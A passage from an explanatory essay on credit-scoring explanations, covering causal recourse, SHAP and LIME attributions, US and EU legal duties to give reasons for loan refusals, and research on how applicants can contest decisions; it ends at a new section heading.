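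$$P(\text{repays}\mid do(a),\,x)\ge\gamma$$

where x is the applicant's present record and γ is a target such as 95 percent. Only actions that affect causes of repayment can qualify. A personal estimate requires equations for how every feature arises. With only a causal graph, and no unrecorded common causes, the method can estimate the average effect for people who share the features the action leaves unchanged.

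A real improvement also makes acceptance likely if the lender's predictions remain accurate after people act. Suppose the lender accepts everyone with a predicted chance of repaying above 81 percent, and an action raises the average prediction to 95 percent. Predictions are at most 81 percent for rejected people and at most 100 percent for accepted people, so the share accepted must be at least (0.95 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 74 percent.

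König and colleagues compared their method with counterfactual explanations and with causal recourse, which accounts for effects among features but aims only to change the prediction. They used four data sets with known causal relations. In one, an employer predicted programming skill partly from activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The two standard methods recommended only that applicants improve their GitHub profiles, for instance by recording more changes to their code. The employer's model accepted applicants who did this, but almost none of them became qualified. König and colleagues' method recommended getting a degree or work experience.

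On data where such gaming was possible, people who followed the standard advice were also unlikely to be accepted by other models of similar accuracy, but changing the model made little difference to those who had really improved. Real improvement took more effort, however, and the researchers assumed correct causal knowledge, which lenders rarely have. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, had suggested the simpler rule of recommending only changes to causes of the outcome, though this still requires knowing what the causes are.

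A lender can also change its model instead of its advice. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit scores. The paper simulates a lender that repeatedly retrains its model on people who have followed its advice, until the model stops changing. On loan data and on records of 30,000 Taiwanese card customers, the resulting models were better at predicting outcomes after people acted than a model trained as if nobody would respond. The advantage grew as people responded more strongly.

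On the loan data, full retraining never reached a stable model when people responded strongly, and the lender had to adjust the model in small steps. The researchers estimated the effects of people's actions by regression on the same data, and the outcomes for the Taiwanese customers were scores from a fitted model rather than actual repayments. The experiment shows the value of anticipating responses if those estimates are causal, but it does not show that the recommended changes would help anyone repay.

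Gaming is not always harmful. If the woman has found a job that isn't in the model's inputs, a higher card limit may get her a loan she should have been offered anyway. König and colleagues also allow that gaming may be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose.

### When a model supports claims about borrowers

Freiesleben and colleagues object to treating an audit of a model as a study of the world, though the two sometimes agree. Raskutti and colleagues prove several results about when a feature that is irrelevant in one sense must also be irrelevant in another.

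When a lender's model ignores a feature, we can infer that the feature adds no information about default beyond the other features if the features determine the outcome exactly and the model reproduces it. Credit files don't determine who defaults, but because default is a yes/no outcome, the inference also holds if the model gives the true probability for every record. The reverse inference, that the model ignores a feature because it adds no information, also requires that the feature can vary while the others stay fixed. Utilization can't vary this way when the file contains balance and limit, because it is balance divided by limit. It adds no information to them, but a model may still use it heavily.

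A lender could instead drop the feature, retrain the model and see whether its predictions get worse. If they don't, the feature adds no information beyond the other features, provided the model can represent the true probabilities and the accuracy measure gives its best score only to those probabilities. The test can mislead if the model is too simple. For example, if risk depends on the square of a feature, a linear model predicts worse without a separate column for the square, even though that column adds no information to the original feature.

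A Shapley value cannot replace either test. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which each feature influences the next and only the last influences the outcome. The first feature adds nothing once the last is known, but it still gets credit from the orderings in which it is added before the last. A value of zero is not conclusive either, since contributions can cancel.

Attributions do not establish what causes people to default. When a lender assigns a feature at random, people with different values of it are otherwise alike on average, so its association with default reflects its effect. A card company could raise the limits of a random half of its customers and compare default rates a year later. This would show, without any attribution, whether higher limits affect default among those customers. The experiment would not cover people the company had refused. Lenders also cannot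 assign job losses at random, so to find out how much losing a job contributes to default, researchers need other evidence, such as workplace closures that put people out of work for reasons unrelated to their finances.

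## What the law requires to be explained

US credit law requires a lender to give a refused applicant the reasons for its own decision. It does not require the lender to explain why people with her record fail to repay. Three EU laws also give borrowers a right to some kind of explanation, and under some European guidance, lenders should explain why the data they use are relevant.

### Principal reasons in US law

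The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives the lender 30 days from a completed application to notify her. The notice must either state the reasons or tell her she can ask for them within 60 days. A lender can't simply write that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

The CFPB's official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, though listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without any mention that she had moved too recently. If the age of her car was a reason, the lender must disclose it even if she can't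 see how it relates to creditworthiness.

The duty therefore concerns the decision and not its basis in the world, which US law deals with separately. For example, a lender may score an applicant's age only if its system is statistically sound, meaning that the lender developed it by comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy borrowers, validated it and revalidates it periodically. Even then, the lender may not count an elderly applicant's age against her. The lender must be able to prove all this to an examiner but doesn't have to explain it in the notice.

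US law also distinguishes between explaining a score and explaining a decision. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that uses a credit score from an outside company in a refusal must tell the applicant the score and up to four "key factors" (or five, if credit inquiries are among them). The Act defines these as the factors that adversely affected the person's score, in order of their effect on it, which is close to a definition of a feature attribution. But under the commentary on Regulation B, disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the separate duty to give the reasons for the refusal.

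### The approved methods and SHAP

Regulation B does not prescribe a method for selecting reasons, but the commentary describes two that are acceptable for a scoring system. In the first, the lender identifies the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the passing score. The second uses the average for all applicants instead. A lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

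Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, as it does in a traditional scorecard. Suppose the risk score is a sum of separate functions gᵢ, one for each feature, and let G be the comparison group. Since higher risk scores are worse, the applicant's shortfall on feature i is

$$g_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}_G\bigl[g_i(X_i)\bigr]$$

This is also the feature's interventional Shapley value when the references come from G. For such a model, a lender that lists the features with the largest positive SHAP values is in effect using an approved method. The hypothetical lender could rank its reasons for refusing the woman by its original table, with the missed payment first, but using the other approved comparison group might change the order.

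The case for SHAP is weaker when features interact, because the points a feature adds then depend on the other features. In the earlier example, a late payment added 0.4 alone, high utilization added 0.2 alone, and the two together added 1.2. Suppose recent credit inquiries add another 0.6 whatever else is in the file. A lender could measure each feature's effect by adding it to the reference record first, by adding it last, or by averaging its effect over all orders, as Shapley values do.

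| Method | Late payment | Utilization | Inquiries | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added first | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Inquiries |
| Added last | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Late payment |
| Shapley value | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Late payment |

All three methods give the same answer as the approved methods when a model has no interactions, so a lender could describe any of them as an extension of the approved methods. For this model, though, inquiries rank first, third or second depending on the method. A lender can defend the Shapley ranking as a reasonable compromise, but it can't easily show that the results are "substantially similar" to those of the approved methods, because those methods have no clear result here.

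The reasons a lender gives must be factors actually considered or scored, which also limits the attributions it can use. A notice based on conditional attributions could break this rule by naming a feature that the model ignores.

The US regulation requires the reasons for a decision, but the approved methods rank contributions to a score. In one of the earlier three-feature systems, utilization received the largest share of the score but could never change the decision. A lender that listed utilization first could argue that it had followed the spirit of the approved methods, and the applicant could reply that utilization was not an actual reason for her refusal. Her argument fits the wording of the regulation better, and the approved methods were designed for scorecards, where a feature that can never change the decision cannot receive the largest share of the score.

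### What the CFPB told lenders about complex models

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars interpreting existing law. In 2022 it told lenders that having an algorithm too complicated to understand did not excuse a failure to give specific reasons. It added that post-hoc explanation methods approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

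This warning applies most directly to LIME, which fits a simpler formula to the model. Exact Shapley values do not approximate the model in this way, but lenders often estimate them by sampling, and repeated runs can rank the features differently. *SHAP@k* (2023), by J.P. Morgan's AI research group, presents a method for identifying the features with the largest SHAP values, with a probabilistic guarantee that the result is approximately correct. The paper cites both the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Such a guarantee would help a lender show that it had ranked the SHAP values correctly, but the lender would still have to argue that the top-ranked features were the principal reasons.

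The second circular, from 2023, concerned the wording of notices. American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence* describes it as a warning to lenders that rely on the bureau's sample forms and checklist of reasons. Reasons that are "overly broad, vague, or otherwise fail to inform the applicant" do not comply. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too general. A SHAP program gives a number for each column, but the lender has to put the reason into words, so a correct ranking can still lead to an inadequate notice. "Revolving credit" might also be too vague, because it names a whole block of columns in the simulated credit files.

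The Act and Regulation B require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, so lenders would have this duty even without the circulars.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) raises a different objection to SHAP letters. Companies typically list the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores in a letter to the consumer. Some of those features offer "reasons without recourse", because changing them would not get the person accepted. The paper proposes choosing features by how far changes to them lead to the desired outcome. This would make letters more useful, but US law does not require it. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so even if she can't afford a newer one. A letter that listed only features she could change might leave out a principal reason, which the commentary forbids.

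### New supervision and a new state law

US regulators returned to the subject in November 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announces a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use "super intelligence" in their ordinary business. "Super intelligence" is the agency's term for what news reports call AI. Jaeger (2026), in *OCC gives examiners a six-pillar playbook for bank super intelligence use*, reports that the framework also covers agentic systems and sets out risks and controls.

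According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the advocacy group Better Markets says the OCC's framework for examiners ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires banks to give reasons regardless of what the framework covers. But examiners who are not prompted to check refusal notices may be less likely to discover bad ones.

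The Federal Reserve warned that month that rent and employment data can act as proxies in unfair lending, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports. A notice that named "rental history" would not reveal a difference between groups, and neither would one that named the college default rates that the student lender Earnest used.

An applicant's rights can also depend on how the lender obtained a record. According to PYMNTS, if the record came in a consumer report that contributed to the refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied the report. A SHAP value can't be used to identify the source, because it is the same whether the rental history came from a reporting company or from the applicant's own bank statements.

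Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose clearly that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show a customer all the data that AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and provide a way to correct errors.

A list of the top SHAP features would not meet the requirement to show all the data, because it leaves out every feature below the cut-off. This matters when the data contains an error. Suppose a bank's records list an applicant's income as $40,000 when she earns $80,000. If $40,000 is the average income in the comparison group, a linear model would give her income an attribution of zero, and a list of top features would omit it. She could spot the mistake in a full list of the data. But if the model uses several hundred columns, the full list would not show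 her which ones mattered, so the two disclosures work best together.

### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right of access to their personal data. Under Article 15(1)(h), this right includes "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The decision must be based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

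This condition caused difficulties when a credit bureau computed the score and a bank refused the loan. The bureau could say it had made no decision, and the bank could say it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score. The EU's Court of Justice considered such a case in December 2023 (C-634/21). A woman in Germany who had been refused a loan asked the credit bureau SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores in general, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets.

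The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that the applicant might otherwise be unable to get the information from either company. The duty to explain can therefore fall on the company that has the model. The ruling also partly removes the distinction between explaining the score and explaining the decision. When a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, explaining the score may be what the law requires, even though the bank set the threshold.

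In February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to obtain the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

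The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is closer to a counterfactual explanation than to a feature attribution. For the invented lender's applicant, a counterfactual explanation would be that she would have got her loan with a utilization of 55 percent.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Exact attributions raise this concern because they can reveal the weights of a linear model. A ranked list without numbers reveals much less.

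Some earlier national rulings required less detail about the individual. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required only aggregate weights, which describe the model across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Such weights may not explain a particular refusal. As Górski points out, a model might give income half of the weight overall while credit history decides one person's case. Aggregate weights alone seem unlikely to satisfy the later ruling, which concerns what a company actually did with one person's data.

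Berlin's data protection authority had already insisted on reasons for individual decisions. In 2023 it fined a bank €300,000 over a credit card application that the bank's system had rejected automatically. The customer, who had a good credit score and a high, regular income, asked why. The bank described its scoring procedure in general terms but would not say why it considered him a poor risk.

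### Two newer European rights

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied through national laws since 20 November 2026, contains a right to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act contains another. The rights differ in when they apply and what they cover.

| Law | When the right applies | What the explanation must cover |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing |
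| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | An assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a high-risk AI system has such effects, and the person considers them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

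Górski notes that the directive sets a much lower threshold than the GDPR, because automated processing only has to be "involved". If an underwriter studies a score together with payslips and then refuses the loan, the decision may not be solely automated, but the borrower can still ask for an explanation under the directive. The explanation must cover how the processing affected the decision, so explaining the score alone isn't enough. The lender would have to say, for example, that the application went to an underwriter because of the borrower's score, and that the underwriter refused it because the payslips didn't match her stated income.

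The directive also limits which data a lender may use. An assessment must rest on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. This requirement concerns the basis of the decision, and a feature's attribution is no evidence that the lender has met it. A large attribution to the brand of an applicant's phone could describe the model correctly even if the law barred the lender from using that information.

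Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, the right to explanation of individual decision-making, is of limited use to most refused borrowers. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027. Article 86 also applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead for credit scoring.

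That conclusion holds for ordinary consumer loans but is too broad for credit as a whole. The directive doesn't cover mortgages or business loans to individuals, such as a self-employed plumber's loan for a work van. Both involve scoring a natural person, which the AI Act classes as high-risk, so Article 86 could still require the lender to explain what part the AI system played in the procedure. Even an accurate list of features can't explain that, because the list would be the same whether the system made the decision or an underwriter only glanced at its score.

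### SHAP values under the European rules

Supporters of SHAP can reasonably argue that it suits the European rules, which call for information that is specific to the person and that she can understand. A short list of features is more specific than a general account of scoring and easier to read than a formula. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) suggests using Shapley scores to give declined consumers a clear and concise explanation derived from data. It describes Shapley explainers as the clearest available method and expresses hope that they will help lenders meet regulatory requirements.

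*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by their potential for compliance with the Act. A legal expert grouped the Act's provisions into types of explanation requirement, based on factors such as who receives the explanation and whether it concerns one output or the whole system. The paper then matched these requirements with properties of the methods. It deliberately left out how a lender presents the results to users. The ranking can help a lender choose a method, but a letter has to comply as a whole, including its wording and what it tells the borrower about the rest of the procedure.

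Górski argues that technical output alone can't satisfy the right to an explanation. In Górski's view, explanation methods grew out of developers' needs, and consumers receive weights and scores that they can't use. The lender can still claim to have complied with the law, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". In earlier studies, Górski and colleagues showed lawyers the output of such methods, passages of text in which an AI system had marked the parts most relevant to its classification. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and were unsure what to make of the marked passages.

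Górski proposes "justifiable AI" as an alternative, based on a distinction from philosophy between the context of discovery, how someone reaches a conclusion, and the context of justification, the reasons that support it. A judge has to set out the facts and the law and argue from them to the result, but she isn't expected to describe what happened in her brain or mind along the way. She can't simply write that an expert witness reached the conclusion, and a bank should not be able to simply refer a customer to a credit bureau's score. A bank's justification would include the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them to the refusal.

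Górski cites guidance that gives some support to this broader reading. It is endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. Under this guidance, a company should explain which categories of data it used, why it considers them pertinent, how it built the profile, why the profile is relevant to the decision and how it used the profile. The second and fourth points concern the decision's basis in the world. To explain why payment history is pertinent, for example, a lender could report that its customers with a missed payment have defaulted twice as often as others. It would not have to prove that missing a payment causes default, but it would need default rates, which SHAP values computed from the model's scores do not provide.

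Still, the comparison with a judge exposes a weakness in the proposal. A judge's stated reasons may differ from what first persuaded her, but she is supposed to accept them as grounds for the ruling. If a bank's model refuses a customer and the bank then writes a sound argument for the refusal, that argument may have played no part in the decision. The bank's letter could cite her low income when the model refused her mainly because of a missed payment. In the United States, this would break the rule that reasons must describe factors actually considered or scored, and it would be hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's requirement to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied".

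Attributions can help check a bank's stated justification. If the bank cites low income but income added nothing to the applicant's risk score and no rule or employee considered it, the justification is false. The legal experts in *The explanation dialogues* left several questions open, including how much transparency the law requires and how to treat intellectual property. Courts have had only weeks to interpret the new Consumer Credit Directive, so lenders can't yet be sure how much detail they must give.

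A list of top SHAP features is therefore best regarded as one part of an explanation under European law. It can help show which of a person's data affected her score. The lender would also need to explain how the score led to the refusal and, if it follows the European guidance, why those data are relevant to repayment.

Górski suggests that large language models could write such justifications from the details of a case and the output of explanation programs, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. The rules would also have to check each letter against the lender's record of the decision, because a letter can be accurate about the applicant and still give reasons that played no part in her refusal.

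## Whether an attribution helps a person contest a refusal

An applicant who has received an accurate refusal letter can work towards her next application (recourse) or argue that the lender should reverse its decision (contesting). Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe recourse as forward-looking and cooperative, because the applicant takes the decision to be sound and trusts the advice. Contesting concerns a past decision, and the two sides are opponents. The applicant suspects an error that the lender may prefer she doesn't find, and she has to make the case.

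Good advice on how to get a loan may not help a person contest a refusal. The woman refused by the invented lender would have got her loan with a utilization of 55 percent, but this gives her no reason to think the refusal was a mistake.

### Three decisions about one applicant

Freiesleben and colleagues define a mistaken decision by comparing what the lender did with two other decisions. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would default. Let x be her true features, p(x) the true share of people with those features who repay, and τ the lowest chance of repayment that the lender tolerates. The lender has only its model's estimate p̂ and the data in its file, x̃, which may contain errors. With 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal, the three decisions are

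$$d^*=y,\qquad d=\mathbf 1\{p(x)>\tau\},\qquad \hat d=\mathbf 1\{\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau\}$$

A lender's refusal is "normatively contestable" if it differs from the decision that fits the outcome, and "epistemically contestable" if it differs from the decision that fits the risk.

The invented lender accepts people with more than an 81 percent chance of repaying, and its model gave the woman 80.2 percent. If 83 percent of people with her features actually repay, the lender has misapplied its own rule. If the model's estimate is exactly right, the refusal follows the rule, though about four in five people refused with that score would have repaid. Those people have a grievance in the first sense, but nobody can identify them when the lender makes its decision.

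Both standards belong to the lender, which wants to lend to people who will repay and has chosen how much risk to take. Freiesleben and colleagues see this as an advantage, because most disputes end in negotiation without reaching a court, and the applicant doesn't have to persuade the lender to adopt her values.

They add two weaker findings. There may be a record close to the applicant's for which the lender's decision would be wrong, or merely one for which the model's probability is wrong. Neither is a reason to reverse her refusal, because the model could be wrong about that record and right about hers.

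### What a surprising explanation proves

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas gave the most detailed account of how explanations could support a challenge. In 2018 they argued that people need to combine explanations with their own intuitions. If an explanation shows the model doing something that makes no sense, the applicant has found a possible error.

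Freiesleben and colleagues tested this intuition by assuming it is correct and asking what follows. They considered three kinds of explanation, including Anchors, a method that searches for a few conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision about similar records.

| Explanation | Intuition it can contradict | What the conflict proves |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Nearly identical people should get the same decision | A wrong decision on some nearby record |
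| LIME | More of a favourable feature should never lower the chance of repayment | A wrong probability on some nearby record |
| Anchors | Certain facts are enough to justify a loan | A wrong decision on some nearby record |

The results for LIME and Anchors hold only under further conditions. For example, LIME's formula has to fit the model closely enough that poor fit can't cause a backwards weight.

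An example from the paper shows why the proofs cover only nearby records. One feature x runs from 0 to 1, and the true chance of repayment equals x. The model's estimate is 2x when x is at most 0.5 and 2 − 2x when x is larger. The lender accepts anyone whose estimate is over 50 percent.

| x | True chance | Model's estimate | Decision | Fits the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Yes |
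| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Accept | No |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Accept | Yes |
| 0.80 | 80% | 40% | Refuse | No |

An applicant at 0.20 could complain that the lender would have accepted her at 0.26, a trivial difference. She would be right that the lender treats similar people inconsistently, but its mistake is accepting the applicant at 0.26, not refusing her. At both 0.60 and 0.80, LIME would report a weight of −2 for a feature that really improves repayment. The weight conflicts with the feature's real effect in both cases, yet one decision is correct and the other is a wrong refusal.

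Intuitions can also be wrong. A lender may rightly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and very high incomes may come from irregular self-employment.

### When a larger loan would have been approved

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German Credit data without limiting its depth, and it refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344. LIME gave the loan amount a weight of +0.0614 towards approval. A counterfactual search confirmed the direction by finding that the model would have approved a request for 1,382.

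Suppose it's true that, other things being equal, a larger loan is never safer. For a lender that requires an 81 percent chance of repayment, the facts could be any of these:

| True chance at 1,344 | True chance at 1,382 | The refusal | The approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 78% | Right | Wrong |
| 81.1% | 80.9% | Wrong | Wrong |
| 84% | 83% | Wrong | Right |

Every row contains at least one wrong decision, but the applicant can't tell from the explanation which row she is in. LIME's weight alone would be even weaker evidence, because the model's probabilities could move in the wrong direction as the feature changes without putting anyone on the wrong side of the threshold.

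Freiesleben and colleagues call nearby errors a very weak signal, since most models have some. That seems fair for the LIME weight but too harsh for the pair of loans, because the two requests differ by 38 and one of the two decisions has to be wrong. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. The pair of loans should be enough to trigger a review, but not to overturn the decision.

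This example does not show how often applicants could find such a pair, because the researchers chose the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual and deliberately overfitted the tree. The tree classified about 68 percent of test cases correctly, while accepting everybody would have been correct for about 70 percent.

### Why Shapley values prove less

Freiesleben and colleagues don't analyse ordinary Shapley values. In a footnote, they reject the version that compares an applicant with accepted people, because it relies on predictions for records far from hers. That objection applies to Shapley values generally.

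Suppose an applicant wants to borrow $1,000 and is compared with a reference applicant who asked for $5,000 but is otherwise identical. The model puts the risk of default at 20 percent for $1,000, 21 percent for $1,100 and 15 percent for $5,000. The attribution for her loan amount is therefore +5 percentage points, which contradicts the intuition that borrowing less is safer. But if the true risks are 20, 21 and 35 percent, the model is right about the $1,000 and $1,100 loans and wrong only about the $5,000 loan.

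When other features differ too, the Shapley value averages several comparisons between records that differ only in loan amount. If all the references borrowed more than the applicant, a positive average means that the model scored the smaller loan as riskier in at least one comparison, which a correct model would never do. That error may involve records very unlike hers, or a made-up person who has no true risk. If some of the references borrowed less than she did, a positive average may be consistent with the intuition that smaller loans are less risky.

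Leonelli (2026) objects more broadly in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation, not the model. This objection, like the CFPB's warning about post-hoc methods, applies to LIME and to poorly estimated Shapley values but not to exact ones. But even an exact Shapley value describes only the model's outputs, not the applicant's true risk.

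### Features the lender may not use

Some challenges to a refusal don't depend on the applicant's true risk. If a lender would have accepted an applicant had her file listed a different race, she can object even if the lender's prediction about her was accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical grounds aside, so their negative result doesn't apply to these challenges.

Huang and Grote consider contesting a refusal the best case for counterfactual explanations. A nonzero interventional attribution would show that the model uses a forbidden feature, but the applicant needs a counterfactual to show that the feature changed the decision about her. The counterfactual doesn't have to describe the smallest change that would have reversed the refusal. Someone refused an interview can object that he would have got one if he were white, even if another year of work experience would also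 have got him one.

The applicant still needs the right counterfactual. A company might reject a woman who isn't white, and also reject a white woman or a man who isn't white, yet interview a white man with the same record. Testing one feature at a time would miss this. With three yes/no features that the company is forbidden to use, there are seven combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023. Methods designed for recourse also leave out features that people can't change, and these are most of the features useful for contesting a refusal.

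Counterfactuals are much less efficient at exposing clerical errors. Huang and Grote imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. She would notice the error if the bank told her she needed a ratio below some figure and her actual ratio was already lower. But the bank might just as easily send her a counterfactual about something else, so showing her the file would be simpler.

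### Evidence that can reverse a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the applicant's own decision.

Retraining a model with a different random seed can change its decision about one person without changing its overall accuracy. Suppose a lender trains 100 equally accurate models, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 accept her. Either the 70 or the 30 are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her.

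That figure describes the lender's procedure, not the probability that this refusal was wrong, and it doesn't determine whether the lender should reverse the decision or follow the majority. Even if all the models agree, they could be wrong because they all lack the same important feature. Testing too few models also understates the disagreement. If the possible models are evenly split, two drawn at random will agree half the time, so the average estimate of disagreement is 25 percent when it should be 50.

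**Wrong feature values.** An applicant can contest a refusal by proving that an entry is false and that the model accepts her with the correct one, as the woman whose file contained a stranger's missed payment could. The lender could reject her challenge only by questioning its own model. She needs to see her data and to try out corrected values, which Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access. Attributions alone might not reveal the error, as in the earlier case of the misrecorded income.

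**Overlooked evidence.** The model may correctly estimate how often people with the applicant's record repay, yet lack a fact that sets her apart. Suppose the woman who lost her job has since found another. If 88 percent of people with her record and a new job repay, the lender's own rule favours accepting her. But the lender's model has no feature for employment, so she has to persuade one of its employees that the new job improves her chance of repaying enough to change the decision.

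Freiesleben and colleagues support this third kind with a theorem that using additional features never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the probabilities are exact. Their proof works for a threshold of 50 percent but not for every threshold. In a hypothetical example, a lender accepts 1,000 applicants who each have an 85 percent chance of repaying, and 150 default. New evidence then divides the applicants into 500 with a 90 percent chance and 500 with an 80 percent chance, and the lender refuses the second group. Now 50 borrowers default and 400 of the refused applicants would have repaid, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 150 to 450.

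The lender still benefits, because its expected profit rises from $400,000 to $450,000 under the earlier figures of $1,900 earned on a good loan and $8,100 lost on a bad one. The better argument is therefore a more general result, which the paper also cites, that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision to the person making it. A lender that accepts this has a reason to consider the new job, but it must then also consider evidence against applicants.

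An explanation can help someone find overlooked evidence. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual reveals that the prediction depends on his vegan diet. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood condition in which patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual shows why his diagnosis is relevant evidence, but he would need to know a good deal of medicine to make the connection.

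Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people put several questions of their own to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the field. Each answer reveals a little about the model and the data behind it, so the lender would have to limit the number of questions. Case workers also cost money. Freiesleben and colleagues respond to similar worries about cost by arguing that a right to contest, such as the one in the GDPR, means little without the information needed to use it.

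### Advice, causes and reasons

An applicant also has to read an attribution correctly. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, showed people SHAP values for applications to raise a credit card limit. In interviews, nine people with no training in machine learning could all tell which features mattered most and whether each had helped or hurt. But four also thought the sign showed what would happen if the feature increased. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so "their values were low and we need to increase them". The opposite can be true, as in the earlier example of the falling risk curve.

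The researchers then tested 316 people online, about half with SHAP and half with curves showing how the score changes as one feature varies. Every question offered the answer "cannot tell from this explanation". The 54 people who saw only SHAP values and a brief note answered 67.6 percent of the questions correctly when the chart contained the answer. When it didn't, they recognized this only 28.7 percent of the time. The unanswerable questions included what the applicant should change to get a higher score.

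Other participants first practised with a chatbot. One version explained why the chart couldn't answer a question, which raised recognition of such questions to 49.7 percent. Another also supplied an explanation that could answer the question, and recognition reached 65.7 percent, even though the chatbot was unavailable during the test. These participants also did better on the answerable questions, so they hadn't just learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. Just providing more charts helped less. In the interviews, some people used a second chart to confirm their misreading of the first.

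People can misread an explanation and still feel confident about it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested 200 people on explanations of disease predictions. For charts of a model's overall feature importance, 68 percent correctly judged a statement that could be checked against the chart. When the chart didn't contain the answer, people who drew a conclusion from it anyway were more confident than those who saw that the answer wasn't there. These charts described whole models, so the result may not apply exactly to SHAP values for one person.

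Specialists make similar mistakes. According to the *Explanation Navigator* paper, Kaur and colleagues reported in 2020 that misuse of interpretability tools was widespread among data scientists. Sarpong and Commey found published papers claiming that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution, and others claiming that a feature with a larger attribution mattered more to the underlying phenomenon.

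Explanations can also change what people believe about causes in the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people how a friend could increase his salary, covering nine factors from an advanced degree to owning an office plant. Some participants read that an AI system would have predicted a higher salary if the friend had owned a plant, and likewise for the other factors. They were more willing to recommend these steps than people who knew only the system's prediction, although the two groups didn't differ significantly in how well they thought the factors predicted salary. In a second experiment, with 271 people, a reminder that such systems capture correlations weakened the effect. Both experiments used counterfactuals, so they are only indirect evidence about attributions.

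There is less evidence on how often people mistake an attribution of a score for the reason behind a decision. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, eight participants found feature-based explanations helpful and clear. One wrote that they "explain well the rationale behind accepting or rejecting the loan". This comment shows that people can read attributions as reasons for a decision, but not how commonly they do.

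### Eight judges

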